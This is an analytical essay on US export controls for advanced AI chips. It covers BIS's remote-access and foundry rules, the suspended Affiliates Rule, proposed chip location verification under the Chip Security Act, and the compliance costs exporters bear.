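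The INF Tech case may make large rentals seem easier for outsiders to discover than they are. Before November the parties had little legal reason to hide such a deal, but a Chinese company that now wants to rent the same number of chips without a license has a strong reason to use an intermediary.

BIS will learn more in the five newly listed countries because it can, for example, question a Malaysian operator about its customers before approving a sale and make later inspections a condition of the license. It has no such chance in Japan or Poland, where an operator with no apparent Chinese connection generally needs no license. The remote-access limit applies there too, but BIS depends on suppliers and operators to recognize when they have reached it.

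Host governments could help, although breaking American rules is not necessarily an offense under their laws. Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, according to Tham. But it will help American officials check companies there, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025, and act against businesses that use Singapore to evade the controls. This gives BIS access to a site once it suspects a customer, but BIS still has to find that customer.

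Johari said on December 1 that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who had bought the chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He asked Washington for the importers' names so that Malaysia could stop unauthorized re-exports to China, as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) also reported.

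The request is reasonable. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new license requirements under the rule, and it would be unfair for Washington to blame Malaysia for missing a buyer whose name Washington has refused to share. ECRA generally keeps licensing information confidential, but it allows the Commerce Secretary to release it in the national interest.

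License applications and the monthly reports should give BIS the names of most buyers in new sales. Its records of earlier sales are probably incomplete, because most Malaysian buyers needed no license and a server shipped from Taiwan would not have passed through American customs. BIS would have to collect many of those names from Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors. Even a complete list would identify only the companies that own the chips, and Malaysia would still have to ask each of them who was renting them.

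BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Operators with existing Chinese customers have to obtain their licenses by February 17, so BIS will have 29 days after comments close to clarify the rule.

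## Would location tracking on chips work?

Malaysian officials had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips because they had no proper records of the buyers. Some members of Congress want exported chips to help show where they are. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters of advanced chips to use some method of checking where the chips are, known as location verification. The chip industry has opposed the bill since 2025, although Nvidia now requires something similar from some of its customers.

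The leading proposals are much cruder than the word "tracking" suggests. GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most alternatives would check a chip from time to time and show roughly which region it is in.

### Inspections, reports and software

The most direct method is to inspect the site in person. In the New York smuggling case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. After that case, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people showing them around as well as test the machines. Inspectors also need to know what should be there, but BIS's records show what sellers have shipped over time, not what a site holds today.

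Video inspections are cheaper. An employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions and makes unexpected requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code. The requests need to be unexpected because a dishonest operator could replace the live video with an AI-generated one.

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. Small samples can work well. If 100 of a site's 1,000 chips are missing and BIS asks for 20, there is about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of the 20 is missing. Avellar and Grunewald think owners could manage this because they already swap out faulty chips. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a relabeled chip.

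Operators can instead report on themselves, for example by certifying twice a year that they still have every chip. This costs little and is reasonable for a large company with a lot to lose, but a shell company would sign a false certificate.

Management software automates some of this reporting. Data center operators already use programs that record each chip's temperature, power use and faults. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional program called Fleet Intelligence, which can also indicate the country a chip is in. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Such software works well when the operator wants to know where its chips are, but if BIS suspects the operator, it needs evidence that the report came from the real chip at the stated location.

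### Timing a signed reply

A timed reply can provide evidence of where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took. The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. H100s can already sign replies this way, because some customers want proof that they are using a genuine chip.

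Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way:

2.5 milliseconds × 200 kilometers per millisecond = 500 kilometers

The chip is therefore within about 500 kilometers of the server. It is probably much closer, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is.

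Whether 500 kilometers is accurate enough depends on the place. Hainan, in the far south of China, is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China. The same result from a server in Hanoi wouldn't rule out China, because the Chinese city of Nanning is less than 500 kilometers away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips near the border of a restricted country may need unusually accurate checks.

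Using several servers narrows the area. If two servers 900 kilometers apart each receive a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip has to be where their circles overlap. The overlap is 100 kilometers across at its widest and about 436 kilometers long.

A cautious designer would also assume a faster signal, because radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond. That raises the 500 kilometers to 750, which makes no difference to the Singapore example but would matter near a border.

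### What a fast reply does not prove

A fast reply with a valid signature shows that something holding the chip's key was near the server at that moment, but not who was using the chip. INF Tech's rented Blackwells would have passed the test, because they were in Indonesia, where the data center had installed them.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore, for example, might serve either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location checks to enforce the remote-access rule, but only a weak argument against using them to look for missing servers.

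A smuggler couldn't fool the server by leaving a computer in Malaysia to forward its questions to a chip in China, because the trip to China and back would delay the answers. Copying the chip's key would work much better, since a cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip anywhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key. If every chip has its own key and the chips share no common flaw, a smuggler would have to extract thousands of keys one by one.

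Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could use fast private lines to make a distant chip look closer. This would fool a system that converts time into distance using typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the fastest possible signal speed. An attacker who took over a landmark server could invent the times. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

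Slow replies are harder to interpret because a chip in Penang with a poor connection and a chip in Guangzhou might both take 40 milliseconds to answer. One slow reply therefore cannot show that a chip is in China, although the method can show that a chip is outside the country.

### When a chip is offline

A chip still in its box cannot respond to a location check. This is a serious gap, because the smugglers in the court cases mostly moved servers before anyone had installed them. American authorities have instead hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

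A chip's failure to respond to a location check can still be useful if someone has to explain it. If every chip had to respond within 30 days of delivery, the servers in the New York case that had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-June, six months before the Commerce Department's inspection. The dummy servers left in their place could not have signed a reply. Smugglers could plug in the real servers for a day before shipping them on, so the checks would have to continue after the first response.

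The drawback is false alarms, because chips also fail to report when they break, sit in storage as spares, or run in a data center that has no outside connection for security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, 4,500 of a million tracked chips would stop reporting permanently each year, or about 12 a day, not counting power cuts and network faults.

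BIS agents, who already average 23 cases each, could not investigate all of these. But one chip that stops responding is hardly suspicious if the other seven in its server still respond, whereas 300 servers that stop responding in the same week are suspicious. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would help BIS direct its limited resources. That seems right if someone sorts the alerts before they reach an agent. CSET also sees leads for investigators as a main benefit and would follow them up with physical inspections.

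A smuggled chip could keep working in China after its new owner disconnected it from the landmark servers. BIS would know the chip was missing but would have no easy way to find or recover it.

### How accurate are the tests?

Engineers have already demonstrated timed replies on H100s, using ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. This shows that the basic method works on existing hardware, but not how well it would work on a million chips when some owners are trying to defeat it.

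*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a related way of locating rented AI chips. It used reply times and the speed of light to draw a circle around each of many measurement points, then looked for where the circles overlapped. One of the 169 points that responded gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

An error rate of 0.6 percent is low, but one misplaced circle can rule out the chip's true location. The test avoided this by discarding the point that disagreed with the rest. A government could reduce such errors by using only servers whose positions it had checked. Deliberate cheating is a harder problem, and a low error rate on ordinary measurements is not good evidence of how well the method would handle it.

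Supporters of the bill sometimes promise more precision than the method can reliably provide. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometers). To locate a chip that precisely with one server, the whole exchange, including the chip's signing time, could take no more than 0.8 milliseconds. This might be possible with a server near the data center, but not for every chip in a large country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the method has "relatively low precision" and estimates that it would take two to four years to develop.

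Location tracking is also harder to secure on older chips, because an owner might remove the software by reinstalling an earlier version of the chip's built-in code. According to the same paper, the H100 seems to have some protection against this, but probably not enough, so a secure system could require new chips. Nvidia's own location technology was reportedly due to appear first on its Blackwell chips.

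### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced a version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a much-revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the new text and compares it with the original deadlines.

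| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirements | within 180 days of enactment | within one year |
| What the checks must show | the chip's location | whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| What companies must report | credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or shows signs of tampering | any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time for repairs |
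| Study of stronger methods | within one year | within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require any methods it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

The original bill covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and products under two related entries on the control list. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let Commerce limit the requirement to products marketed for AI data centers. The draft also listed acceptable methods other than timed replies, including regular on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. It specified that the act did not direct Commerce to require location hardware.

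The change to the reporting duty may be the most useful one. Under the original wording, a company that never checked its customers' chips might have had no credible information to report. Under the March 2026 wording, the company must report a chip that has been out of contact for too long, which makes it harder to benefit from not checking.

The act's list of methods is a weaker point. Rehman complains that the act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones. Commerce could also accept audits alone, in which case no chip would have to respond to a server. The quality of the system would depend heavily on the rules Commerce wrote afterward.

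Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, but its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, relayed a report that Senate leaders of the defense bill planned to include the chip bill in a package of amendments. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

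On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This improved the act's chances, but negotiators had not yet settled the final text.

### Is the technology unproven and too expensive?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

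Foster supports the bill and had nothing in writing, so this account needs some caution. But the CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia's later actions make it hard to keep calling the technology infeasible. On November 30, 2026, the company said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 data center chips and that its records would support BIS audits.

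The industry has a better argument when it says that nobody has proved the system at scale. A hundred thousand chips is only about 3 percent of the number that Nvidia and AMD had asked, by May 2026, to sell to companies with Chinese ties. Most of the customers who chose to use the software probably had nothing to hide. Nvidia's new requirement will be a harder test, but it does not cover American buyers such as the shell companies in the Texas and Florida cases. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026) told senators that the software would help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

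The CAIS Action Fund complains that the industry opposes wide use of location tracking and then cites its limited use as a reason to wait. CSET's sensible solution is to let companies choose their own methods at first and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

Cost estimates vary, even among papers that rely on the same 2024 study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Avellar and Grunewald cite the study for a cost of up to $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites it for a total of less than $1 million over several years. One reason is that the higher estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, while the lower one assumes several dozen.

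Even the highest figure is small compared with the price of the chips. Spread over a million chips, $12.5 million a year comes to $12.50 each, or about 0.03 percent of the cost of a $37,500 chip. But these estimates leave out the time spent investigating alerts and the time operators would spend keeping chips connected and explaining failures. CSET, which considered the wider system, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

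In June 2026 a group of companies that develop tracking technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. One signer, GeoComply, called better location verification a straightforward win for American security, according to NBC News. GeoComply's product page, *Location verification for export controls*, offers demonstrations to export compliance teams, so the company would profit from a legal requirement. Its support shows that someone is willing to sell such a system. Nvidia's decision to use one is better evidence, because Nvidia had resisted the idea for more than a year.

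### Would it make chips easier to attack?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could weaken the systems the chips run, including those of American allies. The concern is reasonable in principle, because new software can contain errors and attackers can try to exploit any program that accepts outside messages. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would also interest spies and thieves.

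Supporters answer that the system would use the signing functions chips already have and would not read customers' data or models. This design greatly reduces the risk if engineers keep the location software separate from everything else. But a secure data center with no outside connection would have to open one to respond to a server. Later versions of the bill avoid this problem by allowing audits or certificates instead.

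Better design could also protect privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that measures its distance from a server without identifying itself. The chip could then report only that it was in a permitted area. Such a chip would need more secure hardware than current software proposals do.

The CAIS Action Fund also reassures buyers that the chip's owner would control the location software. That makes a backdoor less likely, but a smuggler who owns the chip could turn the software off. Supporters who offer buyers this control must therefore accept that the system will often detect smuggling through missing replies.

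### Would foreign buyers lose trust?

The industry's other main fear is that customers will avoid American chips if they think the US government is watching them. Shao (2026), a law student's analysis of the bill, also argues that the bill could harm American chip companies and miss its security goals.

The best-known evidence comes from China, where authorities questioned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 about possible security risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to Transformer, the proposed tracking law appeared to have fueled the authorities' concerns.

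The episode shows that a proposal alone can cause trouble for a seller, since the bill had not passed and no law required the H20 to have location features. It is much weaker evidence about buyers outside China, because Beijing was already promoting domestic chips and had reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia whatever Congress did about tracking.

Many buyers that now have to wait for a license, such as a Malaysian cloud company, might gladly accept location checks if BIS approved their applications faster for doing so. The July 2025 draft asked Commerce to consider faster licensing for chips with stronger security features, but it did not guarantee faster approval. Buyers may dislike the checks if they get nothing in return.

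Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies should provide better evidence than the H20 dispute, because those companies will have to accept location checks or find another supplier. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, noted that the change would particularly affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia announced the requirement only at the end of November, so it is too early to know whether customers will leave.

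### Location checks and remote shutdown

Location checks and "kill switches" are technically separate, though critics often discuss them together. A chip can respond to a server's location check and keep working normally wherever it is. A remote shutdown system stops the chip on command or prevents it from starting without permission. An error in a location system might lead to an unnecessary investigation, while an error in a shutdown system could stop a hospital's or a bank's computers.

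The bill's supporters are partly to blame for the confusion. Before the House bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The original act required only location checks at first, but it also required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A foreign buyer could reasonably have read that as a step toward remote shutdown.

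The July 2025 draft appears to have removed that part of the study. It also added that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require features that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) This wording means only that the act itself does not call for such features, so a company could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one later. The CAIS Action Fund overstates the protection when it says the act "explicitly forbids" them.

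Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. This would address the main weakness of location checks: a smuggled chip keeps working after it stops responding to them. It would also give whoever issued the licenses power over data centers around the world, and give foreign buyers much better grounds for distrust than a timed reply does.

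## What does compliance cost, and who pays?

Location checks would add to the compliance work that chip exporters already do, most of which takes place before anyone fills in a government form. Staff classify each product and keep a file explaining the decision. They screen customers, investigate anything odd, and record how they resolved it. After delivery, they watch for signs that a customer has changed how it uses the chips.

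Staff have to redo much of their compliance work when BIS changes a rule. The December 2024 chip rule alone added eight classifications and revised eight others, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* (2025). The firm's trade lawyers complained of "mind-bending, hundreds-of-pages-long, industry-changing rules" that sometimes came out more than once a day. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* advises data center operators, component exporters and chip factories to update their procedures again for the November 2026 rule.

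The three large penalties that Kessler cited to Congress show how the work can go wrong. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains what BIS found in each case:

- Cadence's lawyers noticed that a customer appeared to be an alias for a listed military university, and worked to end the relationship. The company then went on exporting to another business associated with the university.
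- Applied Materials moved some assembly to South Korea to avoid losing a customer that BIS had listed. Its compliance staff decided that the Korean work made the machines foreign, using a test that belongs to import law and does not appear in the EAR.
- Bosch had a small export controls team that "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with a new foreign direct product rule in 2020.

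Cadence needed to pass a warning from one part of the company to another, Applied Materials needed someone who knew the right test, and Bosch needed more specialists, so better software alone would not have fixed any of these problems.

### Is the Affiliates Rule in force?

The Entity List restricts only the companies it names, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying unless another control applied. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year* (2025), a law firm's alert, calls this a loophole. BIS closed it on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The rule also covered affiliates of companies on a separate military end-user list and of some people under Treasury sanctions.

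The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks before BIS suspended it, and during that time a temporary license allowed some of the transactions it would have restricted, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China agreed in exchange to suspend new export controls on rare earths.

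The rule's suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it until January 10, 2027. BIS filed the extension on a Thursday afternoon, and the rule would otherwise have returned the following Tuesday. Miller & Chevalier had advised exporters to use the year's pause to prepare. Companies that did so had to be ready for November and must now be ready again for January.

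The trade talks still determine the timetable. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the American extension to the truce, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that Beijing had suspended its own export controls on 16 American organizations for another two months from November 10. More than a year after issuing the Affiliates Rule, BIS has not yet considered the public comments on it. If the rule returns unchanged in January, companies will have to comply with a text that does not reflect their objections.

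ArentFox Schiff's *Was It Bird Was It Plane* (2025) warned that the suspended rule could stay in the regulations and confuse exporters, as the diffusion rule had. The rule's status is clearer this time because BIS published formal suspensions with dates, but exporters still cannot tell whether they will need the compliance systems they are paying for.

### One buyer with two listed owners

Suppose an American company wants to sell test equipment to a robotics firm in Hungary. The firm isn't on any government list, but a listed Chinese company, A, owns 30 percent of it. A Luxembourg holding company owns another 25 percent, and a second listed company, B, owns 60 percent of the holding company.

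The Affiliates Rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds the stakes of different listed owners together. It follows the Treasury Department's method for sanctions, under which a company that listed parties own by half or more is treated like a listed party itself. Its stakes in other companies then count in full:

| B's share of the holding company | How much of the holding company's 25 percent counts | Listed ownership of the robotics firm | Does the rule cover the firm? |
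|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | all of it | 30 + 25 = 55 percent | yes |
| 49 percent | none of it | 30 percent | no |

An exporter who multiplied the percentages instead would get 30 + (0.6 × 25) = 45 percent and wrongly conclude that the firm was not covered. The answer also changes if B sells a small part of its stake in Luxembourg, and the exporter and the robotics firm might not hear about the sale.

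While the rule is suspended, the exporter can check the firm's name against the lists in seconds. Under the rule, the exporter would have to get ownership records for at least three other companies and keep them current. Many banks and multinationals already trace owners this way because of Treasury sanctions, so the rule would cost them less. Entity List restrictions can apply to ordinary goods as well as AI chips, so a small manufacturer of pumps or laboratory equipment might have to start from nothing.

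Any rule that covers subsidiaries imposes this cost, because someone has to find out who owns them. BIS could reduce it by publishing the names of the subsidiaries it already knows about, so that thousands of exporters would not each have to trace the same owner.

### Why BIS presumes that a chip is controlled

The second rule applies mainly to chip factories, known as foundries, and to the companies that package and test finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses a weakness in the performance limits. A foundry may not know how powerful a customer's chip will be, because it works from the customer's design and its contract may forbid it to analyze the design files. Performance can be hard to work out even from the files. A customer can also order modest pieces of silicon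 and have another company combine them into one powerful chip.

BIS therefore presumes that a logic chip is a controlled data center chip if the foundry makes it with a 16/14-nanometer process or anything more advanced. This includes many chips that have nothing to do with AI. A company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one with temporary "authorized" status.
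2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

A chip's transistor count is much easier to check than its performance. The foundry multiplies the silicon's area by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter piece has about 25 billion transistors and passes, while two such pieces in one package have about 50 billion and fail. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion.

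For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's introduction to the rule does not give a figure for 2028, which matters to a designer now planning a chip for that year.

BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packaging companies. Other designers could at first be "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or one of several dozen mostly friendly countries and agreed to let the foundry report on them every quarter. The foundry also had to complete a vetting form covering, for example, whether the designer was a real business and whether anyone seemed to be overpaying.

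Since April 13, 2026, a designer has qualified as authorized only while it has an application for approval pending, and the status lasts only 180 days from the date the designer applies. If BIS takes seven months to decide, the designer loses the status through no fault of its own. BIS could easily fix this flaw in implementation by letting the status last until it decides on the application.

### Which designers lost the easier routes

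In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the second and third routes for designers in countries where advanced chips require a license, including the five it had just added. The change also applies to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says this gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

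이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a South Korean trade press article, that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes. 이 expected the change to hurt Korean foundries and packaging companies as well. Six Korean companies, including Samsung, are on the approved packaging list, but their attestations no longer help these smaller designers.

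A hypothetical 40-person company in Singapore designs camera chips for cars. Its chip has 12 billion transistors, and TSMC makes and packages it. Until November 18, TSMC could attest to the transistor count and ship the chip to Singapore without a license. Now BIS presumes that the chip is an AI data center chip, so either the designer has to become approved or TSMC has to obtain a license. A license can cover repeat shipments, but the first wait may come just when the company needs its prototypes.

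In January 2025, BIS said that a foundry that does its own packaging would "know definitively" whether a chip exceeded the limit. That reasoning applies equally to a chip for a Singaporean customer. The Korean article describes the scheme BIS now wants to stop: Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia and split a design into chips that each stay below the limit. A buyer could then connect many of them on a circuit board, and an accurate transistor count for each package would not reveal the plan.

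The concern is reasonable, but a lower limit for these countries would have addressed much of it. BIS could, for example, have kept the attestation route for chips with fewer than 15 billion transistors. Linking enough of those to replace one H100 would be slow and inefficient, and the camera company could have carried on as before.

### What the official estimates count

BIS publishes estimates of how long its paperwork takes, and they are strikingly low:

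| What BIS estimated | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One license application | about 30 minutes | classifying the product, investigating the buyer and waiting for a decision |
| One request to leave or change an entry on the Entity List | 15 hours | business lost while the company remains listed |
| Foundry rule, extra license applications | 375 a year | delayed production and customers that foundries turn away |
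| Foundry rule, other submissions | 1,704 a year, taking 385 hours | new procedures, training and technical checks |
| Extending the Affiliates Rule suspension | no change in paperwork | preparing for a rule that may not take effect |

The extra license applications under the foundry rule would take about 184 hours a year (375 × 29.4 minutes). Adding the 385 hours brings the total for all companies to 569 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that is only about $114,000.

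The 385 hours work out at about 14 minutes per submission. That is too little time to properly prepare an application for approved status, which some of these submissions are, because the company has to describe its ownership and record-keeping and certify that it will comply.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires BIS to estimate only the time people spend supplying information to the government, which is a small part of compliance. An exporter that spent half an hour tracing the owners of each of its 2,000 foreign customers would need 1,000 hours, nearly twice BIS's estimate for everyone under the foundry rule. If it found nothing to report, those hours might not appear in BIS's figures.

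BIS did not analyze the effect on small businesses either. The law does not require that analysis for rules that an agency may issue without proposing them first.

Industry cost estimates, by contrast, are likely to be too high. Opponents of a rule have reason to estimate high, as with the $1 million figure for cloud customer checks, and companies seldom separate the cost of a new rule from the cost of checks they would have made anyway to comply with sanctions or prevent fraud.

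### What Nvidia lost

The largest claimed costs are lost sales, which far exceed any compliance budget. In the quarter ending in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and forecast that the export restriction would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the next one.

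The lost sales are mostly a cost of the restriction itself. If the United States decides that China should not have a chip, Nvidia cannot sell it there, however well BIS writes the rule. The size of the write-off had more to do with timing, because Nvidia had built up stock and ordered components before BIS's April letter blocked the chip.

More notice would have reduced the write-off, but it would also have let Nvidia sell more chips to China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the letter. At that rate, 90 days' notice would have allowed nearly $6 billion more in sales, even if Chinese customers had not rushed to stock up.

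A write-off is also an estimate of a loss, and a company can recover part of it. Nvidia later sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. Its total sales also grew without its Chinese customers, reaching about $148 billion in the first nine months of that fiscal year, compared with $130 billion in the whole previous year. When chips are scarce, a supplier that loses some customers can sell many of the chips to other buyers.

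Washington was responsible for only part of Nvidia's later losses in China, since Beijing discouraged or held up many purchases that BIS had approved.

### Losses among other suppliers

Smaller suppliers may find it harder to replace a Chinese customer. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their coauthors, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell to about 2.5 percent below the level expected without the controls, an average loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion in total. Bank lending to the suppliers also fell, as did their profits and employment.

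The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value. It reflects the losses investors expect, so adding it to lost sales would double-count, and it can reverse if the companies find other customers. The study also covers export controls on Chinese customers in general, so most of the effect may be unrelated to AI chips.

The study's most useful finding for judging implementation is that affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. Unclear rules could explain this, since a company that cannot tell which sales are allowed may give up legal ones. But suppliers might also have expected these customers to be listed soon, or decided that China was no longer worth the political risk. BIS therefore cannot use the study to estimate how much business clearer rules would have saved.

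The paper found no evidence that the suppliers made up for the break with new relationships at home or in friendly countries. This supports Wolf's concern about the revenue companies need for research, though the case is much stronger for an ordinary component supplier than for Nvidia.

### Are customers designing out American parts?

Satellites offer a clear precedent. From 1999, the United States controlled commercial satellites and their parts as weapons, which effectively barred any satellite with American components from launching on a Chinese rocket. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by marketing satellites it described as free of these parts. In 2014, the United States moved most commercial satellites to the less restrictive EAR.

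AI chips are harder to replace than satellite components. A satellite maker can buy a European component instead of an American one, but a company that wants an alternative to Nvidia's chips also needs a factory to make it, and every advanced factory uses American tools. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the November 2026 limit on remote access by building the chip into a mostly foreign machine, because the rule has what Morrison Foerster calls a "see-through" provision, so it would have to replace the chip itself.

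Chinese companies have switched to domestic chips mainly because of the restriction itself and Beijing's own policy, so clearer drafting would not have prevented it. Critics of how the rules are carried out need evidence that buyers in places such as Malaysia or Poland could get American chips but chose others because they did not trust the rules to last. So far, the claim that such buyers will turn away is mostly a prediction. It is plausible because a company choosing equipment for the next ten years has good reason to care about rules that changed twice in the past two years.

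### Does complexity favor large companies?

A compliance specialist paid $200,000 a year costs a company with $5 million in sales 4 percent of its revenue, but costs Nvidia a negligible share. Large companies can also afford lawyers who know the officials and can ask them for clarification before a problem becomes urgent.

The foundry rule favors established chip designers more directly. Its list of approved designers consists mostly of large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, though it also includes the much smaller Cerebras. When BIS chose them, it considered whether each had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have. Foundries handle most of the reporting, so a small designer has less paperwork, but a foundry may decide that a small order does not justify vetting a new customer.

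None of this shows how much business small designers have lost. Compliance was also hard for Bosch, one of the world's largest industrial companies, because it had to apply a difficult rule across many subsidiaries and products. Being small can even help, since a company with three customers can know all of them well.

The main problem with exempting small buyers is that smugglers use small companies. Such an exemption would have helped Hao Global and Janford Realtor. Their suppliers needed to ask harder questions, even though that might have inconvenienced an honest start-up placing a similar order.

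Foundries have had the same problem. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, four years after TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order reportedly matched the silicon. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS issued the foundry rule about three months later, partly because manufacturers had asked for clearer instructions for checking their customers.

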